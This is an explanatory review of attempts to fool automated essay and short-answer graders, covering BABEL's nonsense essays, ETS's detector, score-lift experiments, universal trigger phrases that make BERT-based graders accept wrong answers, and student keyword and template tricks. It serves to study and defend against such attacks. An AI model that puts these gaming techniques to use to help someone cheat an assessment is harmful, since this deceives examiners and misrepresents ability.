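One major engine, Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor, is missing from these tests. In 2012, a New York Times reporter asked Pearson to let Perelman test it, and a Pearson executive refused because Perelman wanted to show why it didn't work. Testing it would have been useful because it compares essays by the meanings of their words, and BABEL chooses its words almost at random. Whether it would have done better is unknown.

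### The 38 practice essays

The most detailed results come from Score It Now, a website where people could pay to take practice versions of the two GRE essays and have e-rater score them. Perelman submitted twenty sets, but forgot the second essay in the first set. The only warning he received was for a 1,071-word essay, which the site refused to score because it was over the length limit. The other 38 essays averaged 5.3 out of 6, and none scored below 4.

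BABEL normally stopped at about 500 words because some of the other engines accepted no more. For the longer essays, Perelman generated two on the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together at random. He lists the length and score of every essay, and grouping them by length gives this table:

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–558 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
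| 621–946 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Sixteen essays scored 6, and 14 of those had 950 to 999 words. The average score rose from 4.2 in the shortest group to 5.7 in the longest. These essays isolate the effect of length better than student essays can, because a longer student essay usually also has more content, while BABEL's essays are meaningless at any length. However, Perelman had only five short essays, and the 38 essays covered just eight questions.

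A test taker would find it hard to write one of the longest essays. The GRE allowed 30 minutes per essay, so 980 words means typing about 33 words a minute without a pause. Writing 490 words, the length that earned a 4, is much more realistic.

Average scores were nearly the same on issue questions (5.4) and argument questions (5.3), although the two ask for different things. The site also returned comments with the scores, including one that a top-scoring essay "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". This reads like a description of what a 6 should mean, and the site presumably attaches it to any essay with that score.

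No human readers scored the 38 essays, but this is a minor limitation because ETS does not dispute that they are nonsense. A more serious limitation is that the scores came from a practice site with no human reader, whereas on the real GRE a person also scores every essay.

### ETS tests BABEL on its own engine

Cahill and Flor worked at ETS. Chodorow, of Hunter College, had worked on the 2001 challenge. For their 2018 study, they took 100 questions from three high-stakes tests, covering five types of task. They picked out the key terms in each question by hand and used BABEL to generate at least 1,000 essays on it. They give the total as 106,239 in the text, but the figures in their table add up to 109,211.

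The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5, and its existing flags caught none of them. ETS, which owns e-rater, thus confirmed Perelman's result on a far larger scale. The scores were a little lower than on the practice site. Perelman thinks this is because ETS didn't double the length of the essays, which fits the table above.

ETS had added new features by 2016. One estimates how natural the essay's wording is, using a language model built from counts of word sequences in a large body of text. Another measures coherence, and a third measures how well the writer uses any source material provided. The 2016 engine gave somewhat lower scores on three of the five tasks, with many more 3s. Cahill and colleagues still called the scores "much higher than deserved".

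They then compared the BABEL essays with genuine essays, which they had chosen so that e-rater gave both groups a similar spread of scores. For each feature, they calculated the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. This is the largest difference, at any value of the feature, between the share of BABEL essays at or below that value and the share of genuine essays at or below it. It is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

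| Feature | Lowest to highest value over the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary sophistication | 1.00 on all five |
| Grammaticality (language model) | .97–1.00 |
| Word length | .97–.99 |
| Word combinations and prepositions | .93–.99 |
| Grammar errors | .75–.93 |
| Discourse coherence | .22–.88 |
| Organization | .39–.77 |
| Development | .26–.77 |
| Sentence variety | .17–.43 |
| Mechanics errors | .21–.37 |

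The vocabulary values of BABEL's nonsense essays did not overlap with those of student essays on any task. On organization, development and mechanics, the nonsense essays looked much more like student work.

The coherence feature did surprisingly badly, barely separating random sentences from real essays on the argument task (.22). It relies on transition words and chains of related words. BABEL supplies transition words and probably also creates such chains by repeating the keywords and their synonyms.

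### The detector

BABEL's essays looked so different from human ones that a program could learn to tell them apart. Cahill and colleagues used a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. Each tree sorts an essay by a series of cut-offs, such as whether its vocabulary value is above a certain number. After training on 165,070 essays of both kinds, the forest correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a separate test set, 21,851 from BABEL and 19,409 from people.

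A single cut-off on vocabulary would have come close to the detector's perfect accuracy, because the two groups do not overlap on that measure. The test essays also came from the same generator and the same pool of questions as the training essays. The result shows that e-rater can recognise BABEL essays, but it is not evidence that the detector would recognise essays from another generator or from a student using a list of impressive words.

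The detector used only e-rater's own feature values, so rejecting these essays required no new features. In the weighted sum, an absurdly high vocabulary value only raises the score, but a decision tree can use it to reject the essay.

ETS turned the detector into a new flag, which it calls an "advisory." To check that it would not flag honest students, Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. The columns of their table add up to 90 flagged essays, or about one in 4,800. The 76 reported in their abstract is the total for one task. Human readers had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 the lowest mark, 1, and given the other a 2.

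The detector is thus very unlikely to harm a competent writer. The low number of flags also suggests that hardly anyone writes like BABEL in an examination, as ETS had expected. However, Cahill and colleagues print part of one odd flagged essay, which is full of spelling mistakes. It mentions a "perusing" section instead of a "reading" section, and says that a flatworm has no "characteristic" predators instead of no "natural" ones. The writer seems to have replaced plain words with synonyms without understanding them, perhaps by running a text through software and then reproducing it from memory. If this guess is right, at least one test taker tried something like BABEL's vocabulary trick.

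Cahill and colleagues also tried a test that does not depend on BABEL's habits. They represented each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in a huge collection of news articles, so that related words have similar lists. They then averaged the similarity between every pair of content words in an essay. Snow and winter, for example, would score higher than snow and gluttony. BABEL's essays averaged between .092 and .096 on every task, while genuine essays averaged between .103 and .135.

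On four tasks this separated genuine essays from nonsense well, with Kolmogorov-Smirnov values from .90 to .98. On the fifth, where test takers summarise two sources that disagree, the value was only .60, and many genuine essays looked as disconnected as the nonsense. This is also the task on which the 2016 engine had not lowered BABEL's scores.

### Which scores were top marks

Perelman emphasized the 5s that remained in the ETS study's charts. He assumed that all five tasks used the GRE's scale of 1 to 6. ETS did not name the tests, but Perelman's identifications, in the table below, are plausible, and the two English-proficiency tasks are almost certainly from the TOEFL. *A few more e-rater notes*, on the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, cites ETS research that scored TOEFL essays on a 5-point scale. The site is not an ideal source, but if it is right, a 5 was the highest possible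 mark on those two tasks.

| Task | Probable test | Top score | 2016 engine's scores for BABEL, as Perelman reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a view on an issue | GRE | 6 | mostly 4, the rest 3 |
| Analyse an argument | GRE | 6 | mostly 3, the rest 4 |
| Support a position | Praxis, for teachers | 6 | about 75% 5s, more 4s than before |
| Give an opinion | TOEFL | 5 | mostly 4 (down from 5) |
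| Compare two sources | TOEFL | 5 | almost all 5 |

Perelman calls the 5s in the last row "a very high score". On a 5-point scale they would be perfect scores for gibberish, so his criticism would be stronger than he realised. In the row above, the new engine would have lowered BABEL's score from the top mark to the second-highest.

The ceiling also makes it harder to tell whether the new engine improved on the last task. If the formula gives an essay 6.5 on a scale that stops at 5, the reported score is 5, and it would still be 5 if a better engine lowered the formula's result to 5.2. The sources task was the only one with the new feature for use of source material. BABEL's essays differed from genuine ones on that feature (.75), yet no scores changed. Either the feature had little weight or the ceiling hid its effect.

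### What ETS and Perelman disagree about

Both sides agree that no student could use BABEL during a test, and ETS concludes that the danger is small. Cahill and colleagues call the generator an extreme form of gaming. They add that ETS sends an essay to another person and typically discards the machine's score if e-rater's score is far from a human reader's. Williamson, also writing about e-rater and the GRE, reports that e-rater and human readers scored certain demographic groups differently, but that thresholds of this kind kept the differences from affecting candidates' results.

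Perelman concludes that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist". In his view, BABEL showed that an essay can have the proxies for writing skill without the skill. He compares these proxies to a large home library, whose owner is probably well read but might have bought the books by the foot. A BABEL detector does not change the scoring formula, so length and rare words still earn points. Students can learn to pad their essays with phrases such as "undoubtedly and indubitably".

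The GRE's own rule shows how far each side is right. ETS's website, as Perelman quoted it in 2020, said that a trained person scores each essay and then e-rater does. If the two scores "closely agree", the essay gets their average. If they don't, a second person scores it and the machine's score drops out. The website did not define close agreement, so suppose it means within one point:

- A BABEL essay gets 1 from the first reader and 6 from e-rater. The second reader also gives it 1, so the result is 1 and the nonsense gains nothing.
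- An honest essay worth a 3 gets 3 from both, so the result is 3. A padded version gets 3 from the reader and 4 from e-rater, so the result is 3.5.

On these assumptions, the safeguard stops a gross attempt but lets a modest one gain up to half a point. The detector adds little, because the human reader already catches the gross attempt and the modest one looks nothing like BABEL's output. It would be more useful where no person reads the essay, such as on the practice site, and Cahill and colleagues suggest giving flagged essays a 0 there.

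They do not claim to have solved the wider problem. They describe a "common pattern" in which someone finds a trick and developers then block it, and they expect BABEL essays to be easier to catch than essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text. They also doubt that essays with less nonsense would fool e-rater as effectively, and cite an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in real essays. Perelman thinks 5 per cent was too little to show anything. Tests with BABEL can't settle the disagreement because it only generates complete nonsense.

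A broader defence is that trick essays are written in bad faith and so don't show how well a program scores people who are trying. This argument is older than e-rater V.2. Attali and Burstein note that Page and Petersen listed the "defensive" objection in 1995, the worry that a computer might succeed only with essays written in good faith. In the National Education Policy Center's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays*, the teacher and blogger Peter Greene grants that BABEL's essays are written in bad faith, but he calls machine scoring "bad faith assessment" because it asks students to communicate ideas to software that will not understand them.

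Greene's answer is moral, but the good-faith defence also has a practical weakness. It assumes that test takers write in good faith, and they have less reason to do so once they know what earns marks and the result matters to them. The defence is reasonable for a practice exercise with nothing at stake. For an admissions test, it needs either a human reader or evidence that few candidates try to game the scorer. The 90 flags among 434,656 essays are evidence only about BABEL's style of gaming.

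Outsiders are unlikely to get better evidence on e-rater. Perelman says ETS once gave him access but later required him to sign an agreement letting it review his publications and have him remove references to its products, which he refused to do. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody outside ETS could reproduce their exact results, because the essays and the code for the features are proprietary. They said ETS was building the detector into a new version of e-rater, which should no longer give BABEL essays real scores. They did not report how that version scores an essay that is merely padded.

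## Experiments that alter real student answers

Experiments on real student answers measure how much an ordinary student would gain by padding an ordinary answer, which BABEL's pure nonsense can't show. Researchers score the answers by machine, change every answer in one way that shouldn't improve it, such as pasting the text in twice, and score them again. The student's knowledge is the same in both versions, so any rise in the score comes from the change.

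ETS patented a version of this procedure. The patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines to gaming*, calls its main measure score lift. This is the average rise over all N answers:

score lift = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [score of altered answer i − score of original answer i]

Suppose three students answer a question marked from 0 to 2, and the researcher adds the same list of words to each answer.

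| Answer | Original score | Altered score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The lift is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67 points per answer. Answer C already had full marks and could not rise, so the same trick produces a smaller lift in a class of strong students. The average can also hide gains. If answer B had dropped from 1 to 0, the lift would be zero, even though answer A would still have gained an undeserved point.

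### Longer and rarer synonyms

Bejar, Flor and colleagues at ETS used this design to test the vocabulary trick on essays. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (2014), they replaced some of the words with longer and less common ones. Three of the four researchers are also inventors on the patent, which describes a program that replaces a word with either its longest synonym or the one that a word-frequency list ranks as the rarest.

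According to Perelman, scores rose only modestly in the experiment that changed 5 per cent of the words in each essay, or ten words in a 200-word essay. He considers that change too small.

The published e-rater formula gives a rough estimate of how much replacing ten words raises a score. If each new word is five letters longer than the one it replaces, the average word length rises by 0.25 letters, which is half a standard deviation under the illustrative figures used earlier for the seventh-grade formula. That adds 0.5 × .075 × 2 = 0.075 points. If the vocabulary feature adds as much, the total gain is 0.15 points. Because reported scores are whole numbers, that gain would change the score of about 15 per cent of essays.

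The formula is linear, so five times as many replacements would give five times the gain, or 0.75 points, and most essays would then get a higher mark. Perelman is right that replacing only 5 per cent of the words could make a real weakness look negligible. The number of replacements is limited, because many words in any essay, such as "the" and "of", can't be swapped for longer synonyms, and a student must know the rare words and recall them under time pressure. A test at 10, 20 and 30 per cent would show where the gain becomes large. ETS could have run one, since the patent treats the number of replaced words as an adjustable setting.

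### Repetition, prompt words and academic words

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, applied the method to publicly available engines from the short-answer contest of the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). The contest had ten questions in science and English, with top marks of 2 or 3. The ETS patent reports what is almost certainly the same experiment, on three engines that it identifies only as JZ, LT and XC. It applied three changes to real answers:

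- repeating the whole answer once or twice more
- adding 15 or 30 words taken from the question
- adding between 5 and 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary

The researchers tried all 53 combinations and recorded which one raised scores the most for each engine on each question. On questions 4, 8, 9 and 10, the best combination raised the JZ engine's scores by more than 1 point on average. If the patent uses the contest's question numbers, all four questions have a top mark of 2, so the average gain was more than half the scale.

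Repetition seems to explain little of this. Two extra copies of the answer raised JZ's scores by 0.18 points on average and affected the other two engines less. Random words from the question raised scores on all three engines, most of all on JZ.

These maximum lifts overstate what a student could expect, because a student wouldn't know which of the 53 combinations works best on a given question. They are still the right figures for a developer who wants to know how badly an engine could fail.

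The three engines scored answers to the same questions, but one was much easier to game than the others. JZ was also far more vulnerable on some questions than on others, even though its basic design presumably stayed the same. A developer therefore can't judge an engine's vulnerability from a description of its design and has to measure the lift on each question.

The patent also describes using the result to adjust the engine so that it detects the trick and lowers the score. One suggestion is to flag any answer more than four standard deviations longer than average, but this might not catch much. If answers average 50 words with a standard deviation of 30, the limit is 170 words, and an average answer pasted in three times has only 150. A program that looked for repeated text would do better. According to Perelman, ETS already had such a check for essays, along with one for essays that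 restate the question.

### Answers that deserve nothing

Another approach is to generate answers so bad that the only right score is zero. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, did this for the ten ASAP questions. They used 25 methods and generated 1,000 answers with each. One question asks how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons, and these are excerpts from their examples for it:

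| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Random characters | fcwowtpmqalwkjxldrldvc bw fhgkter |
| Single words from general English texts | arabian but the aid consultation backed fussing |
| Two-word sequences from students' answers | swallow one they are australia because almost only |
| Mostly nouns | panda eat bamboo koala eucalyptus python America |
| A correct answer, shuffled | bamboo eucalyptus resources eats koalas need eat anything |
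| Text from GPT-2, an early language model | the panda has to eat bamboo to be able to consume bamboo |

Most of the other methods varied the length of the sequences, from one to five words or characters, or drew them from different texts.

Ding and colleagues then measured the adversarial rejection rate, the share of these answers that a grader scores as zero. A grader that gave every answer zero would have a perfect rejection rate, so they also measured each grader's agreement with human marks on real answers.

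They tested a sequence classifier of the kind described earlier, with answer length as an added feature, and a neural network that reads the words in order and learns its own features. The classifier rejected about 77 per cent of the worthless answers, and the neural network about 53 per cent. On real answers the neural network did better, with a quadratic weighted kappa of .77 against .67 for the classifier. Someone choosing by agreement alone would therefore have picked the neural network, even though it accepted almost half of the worthless answers.

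These averages depend on the mix of methods, and 11 of the 25 produce strings of characters that no student would hand in. The methods closer to real cheating were more successful. Both graders accepted more answers when the words came from students' answers than from general English. The classifier did worst on shuffled correct answers, presumably because shuffling keeps every word that earns marks.

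Some of the generated answers also had a little merit. The printed example of five-word sequences contains the phrase "pandas and koalas are specialist", a point that a real student made in answer to the same question, and a teacher might give it a mark. Ding and colleagues dropped one method because it kept producing correct answers, but longer sequences will still sometimes contain a correct idea. A grader that accepts a few of these answers may therefore be right.

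### Why "nswvtnvakgxpm" earned full marks

On question 2, about an experiment on how far different plastics stretch, the classifier gave marks to more than 90 per cent of the random-character answers. It gave "nswvtnvakgxpm" full marks.

Ding and colleagues found that the highest-scoring random answers shared the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg". The first two occur in words such as "constant" and "investigation", which good answers to a question about an experiment tend to contain, and "kg" is the abbreviation for kilograms. The string contains all three pairs. The classifier had learned to associate them with good answers and could not detect that the surrounding words were missing.

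Developers include these short sequences because short-answer scoring is supposed to ignore spelling. A student who writes "bambboo" should get the mark for bamboo, and a grader that counts character sequences can still recognise the word because the misspelling also contains "bam" and "amb". Earlier research that Ding and colleagues cite found that misspelling up to half the words in each answer hardly affected such a grader's accuracy.

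But the three letter pairs can't be the whole explanation. A string of 33 random letters and spaces, the length of the example in the table, has about a one in eight chance of containing any of them. Even at 200 characters the chance is little more than half, yet the classifier accepted over 90 per cent of such strings. Many other pairs must have helped, or the classifier gave marks by default when it found no useful features.

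### The same classifier with different training answers

A later study supports the second possibility. In *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues (2024) built a classifier with the same features and tested it on three of the ten questions in English, German, French and Spanish. They generated 468,000 bad answers. For English, they trained the classifier separately on the original answers from high-school students, a random sample of 300 of those, and about 330 new answers from online workers.

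The table shows the English results for two questions. The last column is the rejection rate for answers made up of single words drawn at random from general English texts.

| Question | Training answers | Share marked 0 by people | Kappa on real answers | Random words rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (plastics) | 1,704 from students | 13% | .49 | 100% |
| 2 (plastics) | 300 from students | 14% | .35 | 0% |
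| 2 (plastics) | 328 from online workers | 59% | .15 | 100% |
| 10 (physics) | 2,186 from students | 18% | .65 | 18% |
| 10 (physics) | 300 from students | 17% | .56 | 0% |
| 10 (physics) | 330 from online workers | 38% | .56 | 71% |

Agreement with human marks on real answers, measured by kappa, did not predict how a classifier would treat random words. On the physics question, two classifiers had the same kappa, .56, but one rejected 71 per cent of the random words and the other rejected none. On the plastics question, the classifier with the worst kappa rejected all the random words.

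The two classifiers that rejected nothing had a more basic fault. When Laarmann-Quante and colleagues fed them random words in German, French and Spanish, they gave marks to nearly all of those too. The suggested reason is that the classifiers may never have learned what a wrong answer looks like, because only 14 and 17 per cent of the 300 training answers had a mark of 0. This is plausible but incomplete, because the full set of student answers on plastics had an even smaller share of zeros, and the classifier trained on it rejected every random string. Perhaps the number of wrong answers matters more than the share.

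That classifier also rejected at least 94 per cent of the character strings on the plastics question, where Ding and colleagues' version had accepted over 90 per cent of random characters. The two groups did not generate their strings in exactly the same way, and they used different software libraries, but the famous example may still be partly due to a quirk of one trained model. This is stronger evidence than the patent provides that a system's design doesn't show how vulnerable it is, because here the features were the same and only the details of training differed.

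Laarmann-Quante and colleagues also tried two tricks that a student might use. The first was a list of nouns copied from the question. Every classifier except the two broken ones rejected at least 98.5 per cent of these lists. The lists had only six or seven words, though, and the classifiers used length as a feature, so longer lists might have done better.

The second trick was to copy random words or phrases from the question until the answer was as long as a real one. On the physics question, the classifier trained on all the student answers rejected only 20 to 27 per cent of these fake answers. On another question, the Spanish classifier accepted about 40 per cent of them and gave almost all of those full marks.

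### What the defences cost

Ding and colleagues tried several ways to make the classifier more robust. They first added features for grammatical structure, such as which noun is linked to which, hoping that lists and shuffled words would lack them. This raised the rejection rate by less than 2 per cent.

Removing the single words and character sequences worked much better. The classifier then rejected every answer from most methods, though it still accepted up to 40 per cent of those made from word sequences. The change hurt honest students who spell badly, because without character sequences the classifier treats "bambboo" as an unknown word. Ding and colleagues warn that this could discriminate against certain groups of users. The neural network also improved when they removed its character features, but it remained vulnerable to most types of answer.

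The classifier's best defence was adversarial training, which adds worthless answers to the training set with a mark of 0. Adding a thousand shuffled answers improved average rejection across all types of worthless answer, and it reduced agreement with human marks less than the other defences did. Shuffled answers probably work well because they contain the same words as good answers but have a mark of 0, so the classifier has to give less weight to individual words. It still accepted some worthless answers after this training.

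The last option was to leave the grader unchanged and send suspicious answers to a person. A filter that looked for non-words caught most of the character strings but also flagged about 3.6 per cent of real answers, or one in 28. At that rate, a testing programme with 100,000 real answers would have to pay people to read about 3,600 of them, and the filter would still miss lists of real words. ETS's detector for BABEL essays flagged about one real essay in 4,800.

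A second filter used a simple language model trained on the students' answers, and rejected any answer to which the model gave zero probability. It rejected more than half of the real answers, because the training set was small and students often used words that weren't in it.

### Two words that turn a wrong answer into a right one

The neural network in Ding and colleagues' study was already outdated in 2020. The strongest short-answer graders at that time used BERT, a language model trained first on a large collection of books and Wikipedia and then on grading. One such grader compared a student's answer with a reference answer and classified it as correct, incorrect or contradictory. Its developers claimed that it outperformed human graders.

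Filighera, Steuer and Rensing, in *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems* (2020), trained ten copies of this grader and searched for a short phrase that would make it accept any wrong answer. The search starts with a meaningless phrase such as "the the the". A program uses the model's internal calculations to find words likely to push it towards accepting an answer, tries combinations of them on a batch of wrong answers, and keeps the best one. Researchers call such a phrase a universal trigger because a student could put it in front of every answer.

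One question asks how a girl could tell which of two minerals is harder. The reference answer is that the harder one will scratch the other. A student wrote "that it stay the scratch", which the grader marked as incorrect. When the words "none exits" were added to the front, the grader marked the same answer as correct.

The researchers searched for triggers on one copy of the grader and then tried them on a second copy. The table shows how many wrong answers each copy marked correct, first without a trigger and then with the most successful trigger.

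| Test answers | First copy, no trigger | First copy, best trigger | Second copy, no trigger | Second copy, best trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers to familiar questions | 12% | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| New questions | 27% | 38% | 27% | 50% |
| New subject areas | 22% | 37% | 29% | 46% |

Filighera and colleagues point out that if 50 per cent of wrong answers are accepted with the trigger, a student could expect to pass an exam with a pass mark of 50 per cent without answering anything correctly. On a ten-question exam, the student would pass about 62 per cent of the time, assuming that each wrong answer has an independent chance of being accepted. Without the trigger, the chance of passing would be about 11 per cent.

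These figures may slightly overstate how well the triggers work. Many of the accepted wrong answers showed at least some familiarity with the topic, so a student who wrote gibberish might do worse. The researchers also tried 20 triggers on the test answers and reported the best, which inflates the results. And even without a trigger, the graders accepted more than a quarter of wrong answers to new questions.

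Filighera and colleagues conclude that keeping a grader or its training data secret is no defence, which goes further than their experiment shows. Triggers found using wrong answers about electricity also worked on answers about other sciences, so a student wouldn't need the real exam answers to search for one. But the two copies of the grader had the same architecture and training data. A real attacker would have to build a substitute without knowing either, and the experiment doesn't test how well triggers would transfer from such a substitute.

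The triggers in this study are odd phrases that a teacher would notice. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues describe two later studies that used less conspicuous tricks. In a 2023 study, Filighera and others inserted random adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers, which made a neural grader more likely to accept them. Human raters found the altered answers unnatural but didn't suspect cheating. In a 2022 study by Willms and Padó, repeating a wrong answer once or twice could fool a neural grader, much as repetition had raised JZ's scores a decade earlier.

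Laarmann-Quante and colleagues inserted random adjectives into students' wrong answers. Their classifier rejected 45 per cent of the altered answers to the plastics question and 34 per cent of those to the physics question. These rates don't isolate the effect of the adjectives, because the classifier would have accepted some of the wrong answers anyway. Score lift is the better measure here because it compares each altered answer's score with that of the original.

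### Essay scorers that ignore large changes

Score lift understates the machine's error when a change ruins an answer. Suppose a program replaces the argument in an essay worth 4 with an unrelated speech. If the machine still gives the essay a 4, the lift is zero and the machine appears to pass, even though the score should have dropped.

*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found that the same neural essay scorers were both overstable, meaning that large changes to an essay barely moved its score, and oversensitive, meaning that small changes moved it a lot. To find out why, the researchers used integrated gradients, a technique that divides an essay's score among its words according to how much each contributed. They also used triggers to find the small changes with large effects.

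The study then gave human annotators the original and altered essays with the machine's scores and asked whether the scores were right. Their answers indicate how much the score should have changed, which the lift does not measure. Human marking costs money, so most experiments in this area use changes whose correct effect the researchers think they already know.

As with BABEL, large alterations are easier to detect than small ones. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) tested a model that simultaneously scores an essay and checks whether it is on topic. One test inserted sentences from a famous leader's speech into real responses, and another repeated some of the student's own sentences. The model detected the altered responses well overall, but it had more trouble when an answer contained only a few repeated sentences, because the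 result was very close to the original.

### Newer tests

The neural graders in these experiments are now mostly of historical interest, as test developers increasingly use large language models for scoring. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) examine how features unrelated to the tested ability affect a scoring system based on a large language model. Researchers still use the method of altering answers, which was invented for the earlier graders, but the alterations are now more like what a student would do.

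*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) applies this approach to medical questions that describe a patient. It follows a 2025 study by Baldwin and colleagues in imitating students who don't know the answer. Some of the simulated answers are words from the patient description, and others are case summaries that ChatGPT wrote. A third group combines the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, the hedge that c-rater was poorly equipped to catch. The scoring guidelines for these questions count such a mixture as incorrect.

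The researchers kept a random 5 per cent of the simulated answers, 15,814 in all. Even in this sample, three answers that were supposed to be wrong matched real students' correct answers word for word. The system's success at identifying bad answers varied by question, as it had with the much simpler engines of 2014.

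## What students and testing programmes did in practice

Researchers can alter answers to measure how much a trick would raise a score, but this doesn't show how many students use it. That evidence has to come from real classes and tests, and there is much less of it. Journalists have interviewed a few students, campaigners have tried out scoring programs at home, and testing companies have published only some of their data. None of these sources can show how much gaming went undetected.

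### Keywords at Edgenuity

Lazare Simmons, the boy with the keyword list, was a seventh-grader in Los Angeles. Monica Chin told his story in The Verge, and *Covid-Strapped Schools Are Using AI To Grade* (Low, 2020) reposts her article. Edgenuity scored his first history assignment 50 out of 100 less than a second after he submitted it. His mother Dana, a history professor, knew that no teacher reads that fast. She watched him do more assignments, looked at the correct answers displayed at the end, and guessed that the program was searching for particular words.

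One question asked how Constantinople's location helped make the Byzantine empire powerful. Lazare wrote two sentences and then added words such as "wealth", "caravan", "ship", "India" and "China". He usually took the words from the article or video the question was based on. He began to get 100 on every assignment.

Edgenuity's help pages confirmed the guess. Besides the all-or-nothing rule already described, the company had a second rule for other questions, which gave a percentage based on the number of keywords in the answer. Lazare's 50 may have come from this second rule, since the first can't give half marks for a single answer. Listing keywords also helps most under the second rule, because two honest sentences will usually contain at least one keyword but may not contain all of them.

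Two students from other high schools did even less work. They pasted the question into the answer box, and one of them said this earned full credit "pretty much every time". This could work because a question may already contain some of the expected keywords. The Constantinople question, for example, contains "location", "power" and "Byzantine", and a list of words that a right answer should contain might well include one of those. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) asks why the platform didn't check grammar. A grammar check might have caught Lazare's list, but it wouldn't catch a pasted question, which is grammatical.

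A third student found the exact keywords or sample answers online "nine times out of ten" but used only three keywords in each answer, because a perfect score might look suspicious. Teachers could not easily tell these answers from honest ones.

Teachers could override the program's marks, and this student had heard of people getting caught. But most of the students Chin interviewed had never seen a teacher change a mark. Edgenuity later said in its defence that its algorithms were not meant to "supplant" teachers' grading, according to the education blog Curmudgucation (2020), but they apparently had for these students.

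The evidence for the keyword rule is strong because the company published it, but there is only weak evidence of how many students exploited it. Chin interviewed eight students, some of them anonymously. More than 20,000 schools used the platform, including schools in 20 of the 25 largest American districts, but that shows only how widely students could have exploited the rule. A developer familiar with the platform estimated that short answers made up less than 5 per cent of its content. If they carried 5 per cent of a course grade, raising every short-answer score from 50 to 100 would raise the grade by 2.5 points.

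Students knew about the rule before The Verge reported it. On the review site SmartCustomer, on the page *How does it automatically grade the short answer questions?* (2019), one user explained in April 2020 that the program looked for keywords, and another was still complaining about it in November 2022. Such posts are weak evidence, and it is unclear whether keyword scoring continues today. Edgenuity is now part of Imagine Learning, whose *Grading Assistant in Imagine EdgeEX* (2024) advertises a tool that suggests comments to teachers on short writing and essay drafts. If teachers read the answers before accepting the comments, a list of keywords should no longer pass.

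### One sentence, 64 times

FairTest, a group that campaigns against standardised testing, describes an older case in *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)*. Zachary VanDerwerker, a pupil in Virginia, tried out his school's new essay scorer, which ETS had developed. Asked to describe his school, he submitted eight identical paragraphs, each repeating "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked" eight times, for a total of 640 words. The program gave him a 4, the highest mark, which was supposed to mean that he had developed his ideas well and used specific details.

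His mother then pasted in the opening of Stephen King's "Hearts in Atlantis", about 290 words on a boy who wants a bicycle, in answer to a question about the qualities of a good friend. It got a 3. When she pasted the passage in twice, it got a 4.

Her second attempt is close to a controlled experiment on length. Under the published formula for e-rater V.2, doubling a text does not affect its vocabulary or average word length and barely changes its error rates, so the extra point must come almost entirely from the organization and development features, which grow with length. But the Virginia program may have used a different formula, and because it reported whole numbers, the underlying score might have risen only from, say, 3.4 to 3.6.

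FairTest's account is undated, so these essays may have come before or after ETS added its flags for repetition. The VanDerwerkers were hardly neutral, since the mother was a leading critic of Virginia's tests. But FairTest prints the texts, so any other user of the program could have checked the result by submitting them. The page also repeats a claim from an email list that a man called Tim McGee typed an essay backwards and got nearly the same score. This is hearsay, and it is hard to believe because the program checks pairs of neighbouring words.

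### Essays learned by heart

The VanDerwerkers had nothing to gain from a high mark, but candidates for English-language tests often have a lot at stake, because universities, employers and immigration authorities use the scores. One such test is Pearson's PTE Academic, which includes an essay task of 200 to 300 words.

Memorising a whole essay is of little use when the test draws on a large pool of questions, so candidates memorise a template, an essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker et al., 2025) reprints one from the internet. It has four gaps and about 225 words of fixed text, which is enough to meet Pearson's minimum length. The template includes rare words ("preponderant", "aforementioned"), transitions ("needless to say", "hence") and a conclusion.

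It is not a good essay. The writer says they do not entirely agree with the trend under discussion, then concludes that its benefits are too great to ignore. The fixed text also contains grammatical mistakes, such as "such an essential attributes". But it serves much the same purpose as BABEL, and a candidate can memorise it before the exam.

Candidates also use templates in speaking tasks, including one that gives them 40 seconds to describe an image. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, a Pearson report (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), gives a template for this task that consists largely of "I can see" followed by colours and numbers. Some candidates choose the colours and numbers before they see the image. Hughes and Clesham say that these responses don't score particularly well. They also describe candidates who put on a British accent or speak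 like a robot because someone told them that the machine would give them a higher score. The popularity of a trick is therefore poor evidence that it works. Neither Pearson paper reports how many points a template used to add.

The evidence from the GRE is indirect. If coaching raises machine scores more than human scores, e-rater should score heavily coached groups higher than human readers do. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared the two kinds of score by gender, ethnicity and country. The gap that attracted most attention was for candidates from mainland China, whom e-rater scored higher than human readers did. Coaching is a plausible reason, because a memorised passage supplies length, clean grammar and transitions, and a human reader who recognises it will discount it. But honest candidates who wrote long, careful essays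 with thin arguments would produce the same gap, so only reading the essays could separate the two explanations.

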